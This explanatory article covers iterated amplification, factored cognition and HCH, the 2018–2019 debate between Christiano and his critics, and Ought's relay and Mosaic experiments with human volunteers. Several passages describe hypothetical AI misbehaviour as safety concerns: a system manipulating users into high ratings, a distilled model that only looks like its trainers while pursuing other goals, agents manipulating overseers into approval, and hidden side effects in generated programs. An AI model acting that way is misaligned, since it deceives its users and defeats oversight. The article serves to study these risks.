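# Iterated amplification and factored cognition: what was expected and what the experiments showed

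## What are iterated amplification and factored cognition?

Iterated amplification (in full, iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA) is a proposed way of training AI systems to do work that no person could do or check alone. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the combined answers until it can give such answers directly, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions. Paul Christiano developed the proposal in the second half of the 2010s. He and two co-authors published the first experiments with it in 2018, while he was at OpenAI.

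Iterated amplification builds on factored cognition, the idea of doing a complex thinking task by dividing it into small parts, each solvable by a worker who does not know the rest. The research non-profit Ought (2018) focused on factored cognition in the second half of that year. Researchers now usually place iterated amplification within scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists it as a scalable oversight method alongside AI critics and debate, a method in which AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

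### The missing training signal

A machine-learning system improves by adjusting itself to a signal of what counts as good work. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. For a game of Go, a program can supply it by checking who won. For labelling images or driving "well", a person can supply it by demonstrating the task or judging the result. They call tasks such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system "beyond human scale", because a single person can neither perform them nor take in enough to judge someone else's performance. A developer could in principle wait to see how things turn out, but in transit planning each new data point would come after a ten-year delay.

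In practice, developers use a proxy, something measurable that tends to correlate with what they want. For example, they might use user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises the proxy hard enough may maintain a false appearance of benefit or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The lack of a training signal for what developers actually want is therefore a safety problem as well as a limit on what AI systems can learn to do.

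Iterated amplification tries to build a training signal for a large task out of signals for smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states two assumptions this requires about people. The first is that a person who cannot do the whole task can still look at a piece of it and identify the smaller pieces it consists of. The second is that the person can do very small instances of the task unaided. For example, nobody can oversee every detail of a large computer network's security, but someone can divide "defend these servers and routers" into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact. After many further divisions, someone can judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

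### Amplification and distillation

Amplification means making a stronger system from a weaker one by letting a person or model consult several copies of it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the step with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes for a task and can delegate up to 100 subtasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that you get its answer immediately. This adds up to 25 hours of thinking to your 15 minutes. If each copy can also delegate to 100 copies of its own, you have 10,100 assistants doing about 2,500 hours of work. One more level brings the total to over a million assistants.

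Nobody can run such a tree for long, so the second step, distillation, trains one model to reproduce in a single pass what a slower or larger system produces. Once the model gives roughly the answers that you and your 100 assistants would have given, you can consult 100 copies of it. The next round then takes 100 calls again, no matter how deep a tree those copies replace.

Each distillation probably loses some ability because the copy is imperfect. Nguyen's explainer, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, says that if amplification raises a system's ability by *a* and distillation lowers it by *d*, a round is worth running only when *a* > *d*. Christiano and colleagues stress that they need only a small *a*. If ten copies working together do "10% better" than one, the team can already teach the single copy something. The copies need not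 work in parallel, and they don't have the office politics of a human team. This is a fair point about any one round, but the method needs the gain to recur round after round, including in later rounds, where the questions are well beyond anything the person could have answered at the start.

### The training loop

The 2018 version involves a person H, a model X that is meant to become capable, and a second model H′ that stands in for the person. It runs four processes in parallel.

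1. H receives a question Q and poses a subquestion that would help. X answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions H writes a final answer A, and the system records the whole exchange.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H does: which subquestion H asks next, and what final answer H gives once the subanswers are in.
3. H′ takes H's place. With X answering its subquestions, it works through a large supply of new questions and produces pairs of questions and answers.
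4. X trains on those pairs by ordinary supervised learning. It receives Q alone and learns to output A directly.

H′ is used to save human time. It only has to learn how to divide questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the task. It has to keep learning because X's answers change during training, and H responds differently to good subanswers than to bad ones.

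At the start, X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer the simplest questions alone, and X learns from those answers. H can then break slightly harder questions into simple ones that X answers sensibly, and X learns to answer the harder questions too. As this repeats, X always learns from a team that is modestly better than X alone. No one ever builds the full tree. Each training answer involves only one level of division, and the finished model keeps no trace of the tree. It may solve as a whole a problem that H would have broken into parts. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole. It also means that, after training, the model may not follow the reasoning steps H approved.

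### An example with numbers

One of the tasks in the 2018 paper is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation σ of 64 elements is a rule that sends each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, with no two going to the same place. Write σᵏ(x) for the place where x ends up after k applications of the rule. H can look up a single application, σ(x), and knows one fact about dividing the work:

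σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To move 2k steps, move k steps, and then move k steps again from wherever that led. (For an odd number of steps, H adds one look-up at the end.)

Say the rule sends 5 to 17, 17 to 40, 40 to 9 and 9 to 22. Asked for σ²(5), H needs no help: two look-ups give 17 and then 40. X trains on many answers of this kind until it can do two applications in one pass. Asked for σ⁴(5), H puts two questions to X. Where does 5 go in two steps? To 40. Where does 40 go in two steps? To 22. X now trains on four-step answers, and the next round reaches eight. The range doubles each time, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so six rounds of doubling are enough. In the last one H answers σ⁶⁴(x) by asking twice for 32 applications. (The number 64 keeps the doubling tidy; the paper's detailed task description has exponents from 2 to 63.)

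Distillation reduces the number of subquestions needed to answer that last question from 126 to two. Without it, the question would split into two questions about 32 steps, four about 16, and so on down to 64 single look-ups.

Errors compound in the same way. The second question starts from the answer to the first, so both answers have to be right. If X were right 99 percent of the time on two-step questions, and nothing later corrected its errors, accuracy would fall to about 98 percent at four steps and roughly 72 percent at 64, even with perfect distillation and independent errors. Training therefore keeps including easier questions alongside the hard ones, so that X can continue to improve on the easier questions while its answers to the harder ones depend on them. The experiments on this task and four similar ones used a hand-written program in place of the person, and they went well.

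### Expert iteration, and the score that amplification lacks

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) had already alternated a slow, strong process with a fast imitator in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They named the method expert iteration and tried it on the board game Hex. Their expert is a tree search, a program that looks ahead through possible continuations, with 10,000 simulated games for each move. Their apprentice is a neural network that learns to predict what the search would choose. After several batches of imitation, the network, which does not look ahead, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. When the researchers used the network to steer the search towards promising moves, the steered search won 97 percent of its games against the plain one. Steering made the search about half as fast, but doubling the plain search's simulations produced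 a win rate of only 56 percent.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero follow the same pattern. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) reports that AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) presents AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 steps of search for a move, trains a network to predict the result of the search, and searches again with the improved network. Iterated amplification replaces the search with a person who consults copies of the model.

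The replacement removes the external score that guides expert iteration. A game of Go ends with a winner even if both players move at random, and the search in expert iteration works towards that result and is corrected by it. Amplification has no such score outside the person's own way of dividing questions and combining answers. OpenAI says that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while amplification builds one from scratch. If H habitually weighs subanswers badly, X will learn to do the same, and no external score will reveal the error. In the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one participant who favoured the analogy still agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and gave this as part of the reason for running the 2018 experiments.

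### HCH, the limit of the process

The training has no score to aim at, so Christiano describes what it is heading towards as HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In his *Humans consulting HCH*, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end.

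Defining HCH in stages removes its apparent circularity. Let HCH₀ be Hugh working alone, HCH₁ be Hugh with access to HCH₀, and in general HCHₙ be Hugh with access to HCHₙ₋₁. HCH is the limit of this sequence as n goes to infinity. A commenter on *Humans consulting HCH* describes a version in which a learned predictor replaces Hugh at every stage, and notes that nobody could reach the limit because each stage takes a round of training and the limit takes infinitely many. A real model would also fall short of the limit because every round of imitation is imperfect.

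Christiano offered HCH as the best specification he then had of a person's considered judgement, the view Hugh would reach with unlimited help. That view would not necessarily be good. A tree of Hughs does an enormous amount of thinking in total, but in practical versions each Hugh thinks only briefly and sees little besides his own question.

### Work without context

The factored cognition hypothesis is that most hard cognitive tasks can be done through such a tree without losing too much quality or efficiency. Ought describes the pieces as "small, mostly context-free", and supervised by people who do not know the big picture. This is a much stronger condition than ordinary division of labour requires. An engineer who designs the brakes for a car knows that it is a car. She can see when a specification makes no sense, ask a colleague about it, and draw on years of experience. A worker in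 a factored task has only a few minutes and the wording of one question, and lacks any context that the person above left out of it.

Christiano and colleagues sketch how to divide up a comparison of two transit designs, and some of the subquestions need little context. Somebody can look up comparable construction projects and estimate their costs without knowing why anyone wants the figures. Other subquestions involve deciding how to trade immediate costs against distant ones, or which risks are acceptable. It is harder to see how a stranger to the project could answer these unless the question includes a good deal about what the city wants. Christiano and colleagues also point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, but the members of an organisation share a goal and a great deal of background, so their success is weak evidence about workers who share neither.

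The pieces are kept small for two reasons. A person can supply many examples of ten minutes' work but very few of ten years' work, so short pieces suit a method that has to learn from human behaviour. Small pieces also make it possible to work with very large material. In the 2018 design, for example, H never reads a hundred-page planning document in full, only the parts needed to answer a given question. Eight years after the first experiments, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* still treats which tasks can usefully be divided this way as an open question, and its list of known failures includes subtasks that are under-specified or have lost their context.

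### Good answers and trustworthy answers

Whether divided work can match undivided work is a question about capability, and volunteers can test it without any AI. Whether the result stays trustworthy is a separate question. In comments on Nguyen's explainer, Christiano says he hoped the method would produce a system that tries to do what its user wants and never tries to do something catastrophic. A tree of workers could give excellent answers and still fall short of that goal. Amplification could cause the failure if steps that each look harmless add up to something nobody would have approved. Distillation could cause it if the model learns to produce answers that look like the team's while pursuing something else. It is also possible for a tree of careful, honest workers to make no progress on a hard problem.

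The general training method does not by itself make a system trustworthy. In the same comments, Christiano separates it from his safety proposal. He says a developer can use the same cycle to maximise an ordinary reward function, and will then get a powerful system with the ordinary dangers. His proposal requires the system to be trustworthy, and he also holds that a safe method must be competitive. If dividing the work lowers quality too much, developers will be under pressure to train their systems some other way, however trustworthy the divided version is.

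## What did proponents and critics expect before the tests?

The debate over iterated amplification in 2018 and 2019 involved four claims that later evidence could support or undermine:

1. People can divide hard tasks into small pieces and still get good results.
2. People can check a long argument piece by piece, even if none of them follows the whole of it.
3. A developer can train a model this way at a cost that competes with other methods.
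4. The trained model stays as trustworthy as the people and models it learned from.

Christiano and colleagues thought it "likely" that the method would work on real tasks beyond human scale, and left a convincing demonstration to later work. In October 2018, OpenAI said the idea was in its "very early stages" and hoped it "could prove to be a scalable approach to AI safety". Ought treated factored cognition as an open research question. None of these three proponents gave a probability for any of the four claims, which makes their expectations hard to score. "Likely" could mean 60 percent or 95 percent, and a failure counts much more heavily against a forecast of 95 percent. The most precise forecast came from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and concerned a single programming puzzle.

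### Dividing hard tasks

Christiano and his co-authors needed only a modest version of the first claim, that several coordinated copies of a model would do even slightly better than one. They relied on their transit example and on the success of human organisations. They acknowledged that their experiments couldn't show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks, because a hand-written program had done all the dividing.

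In a talk in April and May 2018, Ought asked whether factored cognition could reproduce what one person can do over a long stretch of time, for essentially all important tasks. If it could, Ought also asked whether a large enough tree of workers could outperform every other systematic way of solving problems.

Ought's design gives each worker a "workspace" containing one question. The worker can take notes, ask subquestions or reply. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for a different person, who might have 15 minutes to work on it. A budget limits how far this tree of workspaces can grow. Messages can include pointers, which refer to something large, such as a book, without copying its text.

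A tree like this can run any computer program, because each worker can carry out one small step. Ought concluded that the tree would fail at a problem only if people working on short tasks couldn't come up with the right program. Ought didn't worry much about how much work the program took, since a distilled model would eventually replace the tree. This allowed for very inefficient ways of dividing the work. For example, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another in a language none of them knows, the workers might build up the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of phrases in it.

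The speaker was relatively optimistic about causal reasoning, where each step can make sense by itself and slightly simplify the problem. He was much less sure about a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. Someone who has read that far has built up concepts by solving many easier problems, and a stranger with 15 minutes lacks that preparation. He said it wasn't entirely clear how written notes could replace that learning.

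Ought planned to test the method where it seemed most likely to fail. Its challenge problems included puzzles that people solve only after a night's sleep, textbook exercises, and checking whether a politician's statement is true. Success on such problems would have been impressive, but failure would have been fairly weak evidence about how the method would perform on easier work.

The modest version would fail if a coordinated team did no better than one of its members. The ambitious version is harder to refute, because a tree that fails with a hundred workers might succeed with a million. Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, written in summer 2019, describes a real counterexample as a task that requires one mind to go through all the relevant information. She suggests writing poetry and finding a mathematical proof as possible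 examples. In an experiment with volunteers, a practical sign of trouble would be that work doesn't accumulate, leaving the tenth person no better placed than the first.

### Checking an argument in pieces

In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano described an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People could approve the design and see what happens, or they could refuse everything they don't understand, which would mean permanently giving up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

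Factored evaluation would avoid this choice by having different people each check one step of an argument without seeing the other steps. An argument for a statement *s* can be a list of supporting statements *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, together with the claim that these jointly imply *s*. Each supporting statement can then have its own argument, and so on until every piece is small enough for one person to judge.

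For iterated amplification to train a model on scores as well as examples, a team of weaker models would need to rate a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model would learn to get higher ratings. Nguyen points out that this assumes many weak systems working together can oversee a strong one. In its 2018 talk, Ought asked a related question, whether human fact-checkers would do as well if they had to combine all the evidence explicitly. Fact-checkers seem to adjust an overall impression as they read, using rules of thumb they can't easily put into words. Ought didn't predict the answer.

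The claim would fail if checkers regularly approved bad arguments whose steps each looked fine, or rejected good ones because a step made no sense out of context. Even small error rates matter. If checkers wrongly objected to one sound step in a hundred, and their mistakes were independent, a sound argument with 100 steps would get through without any objection only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). People would need a way to review objections, and the reviewers would lack context too.

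### Training at a competitive cost

In his comments on Nguyen's explainer, Christiano hoped that developers would use iterated amplification every time they trained a system with deep learning. He counted the project a success only if the resulting models could compete with the best AI anyone was making. Nguyen reports Christiano's estimate that a safe system needs to be about 90 percent as efficient as its unsafe alternatives. This figure is a threshold for success, not the probability he gave to reaching it. He also saw value in a partial success, with models that couldn't match the competition but still helped people in important ways.

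Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about how much human work iterated amplification would need. In their toy experiments, the program standing in for the person answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. They expected realistic tasks to need far more queries, but thought the advantage would probably remain, because dividing a task with a model's help is easier than solving it unaided.

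Dividing a task into parts may be easier than doing it when a person can't do the task at all, but this is doubtful for things people do by intuition. Ought gave the example of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, and said that finding the right division is substantially harder than doing the task. A native speaker can see the contradiction at once but would struggle to write down the steps.

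The toy experiments also used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. If the 90 percent standard applies to training computation, a doubling misses it by a wide margin. Ought said that distilling a tree's work in rich domains would require machine learning substantially better than what existed in May 2018, and that some domains would "almost certainly" resist efficient distillation even with such improvements. It added that a competitive system would probably need reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward, rather than imitation alone.

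A developer could test the claim by training two models with similar data and computation, one by amplification and one by the best ordinary method. If the amplified model were clearly and persistently worse, that would count against the claim. Nguyen adds that the proposal could become irrelevant without losing such a comparison if researchers developed a much stronger kind of AI to which the method doesn't apply.

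### Keeping the model trustworthy

Ought saw reason to hope that divided work would be safe, because any bad outcome would have to result from a series of reasoning steps that people had endorsed. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" but a much better starting point than a system trained only for results. This argument applies best to the tree itself, because a distilled model need not follow those steps.

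Christiano's own argument depended on AI systems being corrigible, meaning that they keep their users in control and help them find and correct the systems' mistakes. Nguyen reports that Christiano thought corrigibility should be relatively easy to learn well enough, and that a partly corrigible system would become more corrigible as it grew. An AI doesn't need a deep understanding of human values to work out that people would object to being deceived or killed. According to Nguyen, Christiano was quite pessimistic about the proposal if corrigibility turned out to be impossible or extremely difficult.

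The proposal included several safeguards. One was to have several copies answer the same subquestion and take the majority view. If each of three copies fails with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the majority fails with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

A failure rate of 1 percent thus falls to about 0.03 percent. But copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently, and a question that reliably misleads one will mislead all three. A second safeguard therefore limits how much information any copy sees, in the hope that inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour are rare and complex. During distillation, the amplified team would also inspect the new model's reasons for its answers and search for inputs that make it misbehave.

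These measures could make failure less likely but could not prove that a system is corrigible. The claim would be false if every component passed inspection but the whole system, or the model trained on it, still pursued something its components would not have approved of. Good behaviour in an experiment is weaker evidence, since a weak model may behave well only because it can't do much harm.

### Yudkowsky's objections

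Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote up his objections to Christiano's proposal in March 2018 and published them with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. He warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal. His general complaint was that Christiano's answer to one difficulty tended to make another worse, so Yudkowsky couldn't find a single version of the scheme in which everything worked.

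Yudkowsky first questioned how the trustworthiness of individual people would carry over to the system they formed. Christiano had described to him a system of people who each work for a single day and pass messages without knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. That person can't make the room order a meal he likes, because he doesn't understand what it is ordering. Likewise, good people could carry out the steps of a dangerous plan because none of them understands the plan.

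Nguyen presents the objection as a dilemma. If HCH, the unlimited tree of people consulting copies of themselves, gets its intelligence from its individual members, it can't become very powerful. If the intelligence comes from their interactions, those interactions could also make the system incorrigible even though its members are corrigible.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is safe because its parts are. In his view, a system becomes dangerous when something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful optimisation together, which would leave the original problem unsolved. Yudkowsky expected this to happen, because a tree of agents powerful enough to search for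 answers its members approve of might find ways to manipulate them into approving.

Yudkowsky proposed a test case using copies of an agent that knows arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then stops. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives without computing them all. He doubted that someone without a real understanding of calculus could grasp the idea, let alone discover it. In his view, the tree would succeed only if its members blindly executed a program that was itself intelligent, like a dog trained to operate a computer. Ought's argument that a tree can run any program doesn't answer this, because Yudkowsky's worry is that the workers would be running a program they don't understand.

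Christiano said the obvious way to settle the matter was to run the experiment, though inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He believed amplification could do things that looked even harder to him, and asked Yudkowsky to say more precisely what would and wouldn't work. Neither gave a numerical estimate for the example. Ought's textbook problem, presented only weeks later, raises much the same difficulty in a form that volunteers could help to test. It asks whether workers who each contribute only briefly can build up concepts that normally take one person a long time to learn.

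The time limit on each worker was central to the dispute. Yudkowsky thought that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but he objected to workers who stop after a day. The limit existed because it would be difficult to collect enough month-long examples for training. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected that even people who work only briefly would eventually converge on good enough answers. This expectation restated the factored cognition hypothesis, and Christiano attributed the disagreement to different views of how far cognitive work can be decomposed.

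Yudkowsky's other main objection was about distillation. Suppose a developer trains an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that a program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because its output would have no properties that the person's output lacks. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in the proposal, but he thought that exact imitation would itself require an extremely powerful AI, and that the protection could disappear quickly as the imitation became less exact.

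Christiano agreed that exact imitation wasn't plausible and said he didn't rely on it. He hoped that a stronger overseer with access to the new model's internal workings could recognise harmful side effects, and that other techniques could find the situations where the model was likely to behave badly. He considered both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He said he would largely conclude that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either problem was impossible to solve. This is the clearest statement from a proponent of what would have changed his mind, although proving that a problem is impossible to solve is much harder than failing to solve it.

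Language models can now imitate human writing well enough to do useful work, which weakens the suggestion that useful imitation would arrive only with dangerously powerful AI. Their imitations are inexact, so the problem of hidden side effects remains.

### Wei Dai's doubts about HCH

The computer engineer Wei Dai argued that HCH could be dangerous even if dividing tasks worked quite well, because it might be better at some kinds of task than others. Nguyen illustrates Dai's objection with the example that designing more destructive nuclear weapons may be easier to divide up than finding ways to help people cooperate peacefully. A method that works only on the first kind of problem could leave the world worse off than one that fails on both.

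Nguyen thinks the imbalance could be greater in AI systems than in a tree of people, because models learn best where data and feedback are plentiful, as they are in engineering but not in moral philosophy. So a model could become very capable before it was good at judging when to consult its users.

Wei Dai's second objection was that a corrigible assistant tries to find out what its users want, but its questions and explanations will also influence what they want. People would accept some of this influence and object to the rest, and it may be extremely hard to specify the difference or check that a system respects it.

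Christiano reviewed only the first third to half of Nguyen's document, and his comments there don't answer these objections directly, but they do narrow what he was promising. He said that iterated amplification isn't really meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes, only catastrophic actions that the AI intends. He accepted that an AI trying to do what people want could still contribute to a catastrophe. Users could respond by making it more competent or by not using it where a failure would be catastrophic, as they would with a well-meaning human assistant. Christiano therefore concedes much of Wei Dai's first point and relies on people to judge where to use the system.

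Nobody can build HCH to test these doubts, but experiments can show whether tasks with checkable answers are easier to divide than tasks that depend on values. If they are much easier, that would support Wei Dai's concern, even if the average result favored factored cognition.

### Two predictions about the human experiments

Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 paper, proposed a game called relay programming to explore these questions. Each player works on a programming puzzle for ten minutes, then passes an email to the next player. One puzzle he suggested asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to give exactly five cubes, counting the original. He was 75 percent confident that he could solve it alone in five hours. He considered it an open question how much the ten-minute limit would slow a team down. He guessed that building a web application's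 user interface, where the tasks come in an obvious order, would take less than twice as long under the limit.

Shah was more pessimistic about the cube puzzle. In a comment before anyone had played, he predicted a slowdown of more than 50 times, which would turn Shlegeris's five hours into more than 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. He reasoned that explaining a problem is difficult even between two copies of the same person, and harder between strangers. He suspected that the team would never finish unless it included an expert who could solve the puzzle in under ten minutes, but added that this was too simple, since players might develop better strategies over time.

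He thought a 45-minute puzzle would be much more feasible. But he found it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four players' work, find the solution alone and leave later players to write the code. A participant later described something very similar happening in the games.

The comment survives only in Shah's own 2022 quotation, in which he bolded the parts that matched the results. As quoted, it is still a good forecast, with a number for one puzzle and a specific mechanism for the other. The slowdown figure is hard to check without knowing how long the same players would have taken to solve the puzzle alone. It is also less damaging to iterated amplification than the prediction about the fifth player. Ought was prepared to accept very inefficient divisions of work, and iterated amplification can tolerate slow teams if distillation makes their abilities quick to use.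 But a team that succeeds by ignoring its earlier work, as the fifth-player prediction describes, has gained nothing from dividing the task.

Shah wasn't predicting that divided work would fail in general. In 2022 he said he would have been significantly more optimistic if each player had been given 30 minutes, though he found no earlier statement where he had said so.

The researcher John Wentworth also claimed to have expected the result. In 2022 he recalled that Christiano had told him about HCH and Ought's forthcoming experiment in the summer of 2019. Wentworth thought the idea was hopeless because coordination between people is scarce and difficult, even when everyone means well. He remembered asking Christiano for his fallback plan when the experiments inevitably failed, and that Christiano answered that he would return to more foundational research.

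Wentworth went on to describe the relay game, which had ended in November 2018, more than half a year before the summer 2019 conversation in which he recalled predicting its outcome. He may have misremembered the year, but a recollection from 2022 can't establish that. A conversation in summer 2019 would more naturally have been about Ought's factored evaluation experiments, which Ought's list of outputs shows were presented in June 2019 and covered in a technical report in January 2020. Wentworth's recollection is evidence that he was sceptical of HCH by 2019, but it can't count as a forecast of the relay results.

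## Could people solve hard problems in short, separate pieces of work?

Ought began testing factored cognition on people in the autumn of 2018 with two concurrent experiments. In one, called Relay, programmers took ten-minute turns on a shared puzzle. In the other, people used a web application called Mosaic to answer reading questions by splitting them into a tree of subquestions. Participants in both experiments solved some problems but seemed to need much more time than one person working alone.

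Ought described the experiments as exploratory. It wanted to find out how to run such tests, and it didn't expect the early ones to provide much evidence for or against factored cognition. In 2022 Wentworth nonetheless cited the relay as confirmation that people divide problems badly, and Shah and Wei Dai replied to him.

### Ten minutes per player

The relay was Shlegeris's game played in a shared document instead of an email chain. Ben Goldhaber wrote the software and ran the games between September and November 2018. Volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematics and a working program. The first player saw only the puzzle, and wrote notes in a Google document and code in an online editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and code. A chain of players ended when someone produced the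 right answer, which the website checks automatically.

A simple Project Euler puzzle shows what a good handover would look like. It asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. (For the number 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 down to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1.) Write *p*(*n*, *m*) for the number of ways to make *n* from parts no larger than *m*. A sum of this kind either contains no part equal to *m*, or contains at least one, which you can take away. So

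*p*(*n*, *m*) = *p*(*n*, *m* − 1) + *p*(*n* − *m*, *m*)

To succeed, relay players had to leave each other messages like this equation. A player who receives it with its starting values and the instruction to compute *p*(100, 99) can write the program in ten minutes without following the argument, while a player who receives a note about "some kind of recursion on the biggest number" has to do the thinking again.

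The organisers expected each puzzle to take one of their players 20 to 90 minutes alone, and the relay to be substantially slower. By Ought's count at the end of 2018, 98 people had signed up and taken 281 turns on 40 problems, spending about 47 hours in total. A later count gave 103 people and 48 hours. In both counts, players solved four of the 40 problems.

Players solved only four of the 40 problems, partly because most chains stopped early. The players were spread across so many problems that each problem received an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes of work. Fifteen problems had fewer than five turns, or 40 minutes at most. A competent programmer who had to stop after 40 minutes would also have left many of these puzzles unsolved.

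In the chain for a puzzle called Prize Strings, players built quickly on each other's work and reached the right answer in three turns. That took about half an hour, well within the range for one person working alone. Seven people steadily improved a mathematical solution to Empty Chairs but didn't finish it. Players made 13 attempts at A Scoop of Blancmange and ended with an answer that was wrong by 0.00000001, so the chain counts as a failure although they had done nearly all the work.

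### The 41-player chain

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers. The task was to count the numbers below a very large limit that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by exactly one, as those in 4565 do.

The players made substantial progress, but one line of their program had a mistake that nobody had found by the end. The program kept a row of true-or-false marks to record which digits a number contained. The faulty line set the mark for the number's first digit to false. Unless that digit appeared again later in the number, the program would treat it as missing and leave the number out of the count.

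A small test would probably have exposed the mistake. Only one ten-digit number has both properties, 9,876,543,210, because ten different digits that change by one each time must run either down from 9 or up from 0, and a number can't start with zero. The 9 never comes back, so the faulty program would presumably have found no such number. But people would need some understanding of the puzzle to think of this test, and of the code to work out why it failed. The program had become large enough that ten minutes left little time for either.

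If this puzzle fell within the organisers' range, the chain worked for at least four and a half times as long as a single person would have needed, and still failed. A programmer working alone could have written the same bad line, but she would have remembered writing it and could have rechecked it when the totals looked wrong.

### Which habits helped

Several habits seemed to make the next player's turn more useful. Players began using square brackets or struck-out text in the shared notes to show others which parts to skip. Ought recommended spending part of a turn restating the problem more simply for the next player, writing tests for subproblems, and keeping a task list that separated tasks ready to start from those still vague. But Ought said it hadn't yet learned anything substantial about which strategies were most promising.

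One player later recalled making the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step. On a puzzle about prime numbers, for example, the program needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. On other puzzles, the player opened a ten-page document full of failed attempts with no clear next step. Reading the problem and the notes sometimes took the whole turn.

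Short turns can leave little time for work once a player has read the earlier notes. If catching up takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn contains two useful minutes, and an hour of relay contains 12. With 30-minute turns and the same notes, an hour contains 44. This fits Shah's remark that he would have been much more optimistic about half-hour turns. Tidying the notes can also be worth a whole turn. A player who spends ten minutes cutting the reading time from eight minutes to five gives up two useful minutes, and every later player gains three.

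A reader of the results suggested telling one in every few players to only organise the notes. The same player replied that participants had come up with this strategy themselves in at least one document. The player thought tidying helped less than dividing the remaining work into tasks that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, but dividing it that way wasn't always possible. Finding a bug, for instance, often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

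Ought found that players needed several games to get used to working this way, because the team did better when individuals stopped trying to make as much direct progress as possible. Most players took part only a few times. Some could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so we can't easily tell which failures came from dividing the work. Players also couldn't be confident that the code they inherited from strangers was correct. To deal with these problems, Ought started experiments with small, stable teams.

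Goldhaber later concluded that the relay provided little evidence about the larger scientific question. The groups found the puzzles hard, but that could have been because of the choice of puzzles, the make-up of the teams or the software. The organisers had never timed comparable people working alone under the same conditions, so they said only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient at such puzzles.

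### Reading questions in a tree

In a relay, players work one after another, and each can see the original puzzle and everything earlier players wrote, if there is time to read it. Mosaic instead used the tree of separate workspaces that Ought had described in its 2018 talk.

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour Mosaic sessions online, about one a week. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Together they spent about 50 hours, including time discussing strategy. In six of the seven sessions they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. All but the last session had a time limit, usually 90 seconds for each workspace.

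Ninety seconds is too short to read a long passage carefully and choose between several answers, so participants had to ask narrower questions, such as what a particular paragraph claims or whether a phrase supports one of the options, and combine the replies. Each original question gradually became a tree of narrower ones. In the second session, the group worked on five SAT questions and produced five trees.

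Running a tree also took a lot of organisation. Ought had planned to let a person decide who worked on which piece, but this proved harder than expected, so the developer Zak Miller added automatic scheduling. The scheduler kept two people from working on the same piece, spread effort evenly over the main questions, and made sure subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them. Miller also gave each workspace a time budget, and its worker could pass part of that time on to new subquestions.

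The participants still needed shared rules. For example, a worker given more time than a question seemed to need could use it all or send some back. Neither choice is obviously right, but a tree works better if everyone makes the same one. The group collected proposed norms in a document, but by the end of the seven sessions people still didn't follow them consistently.

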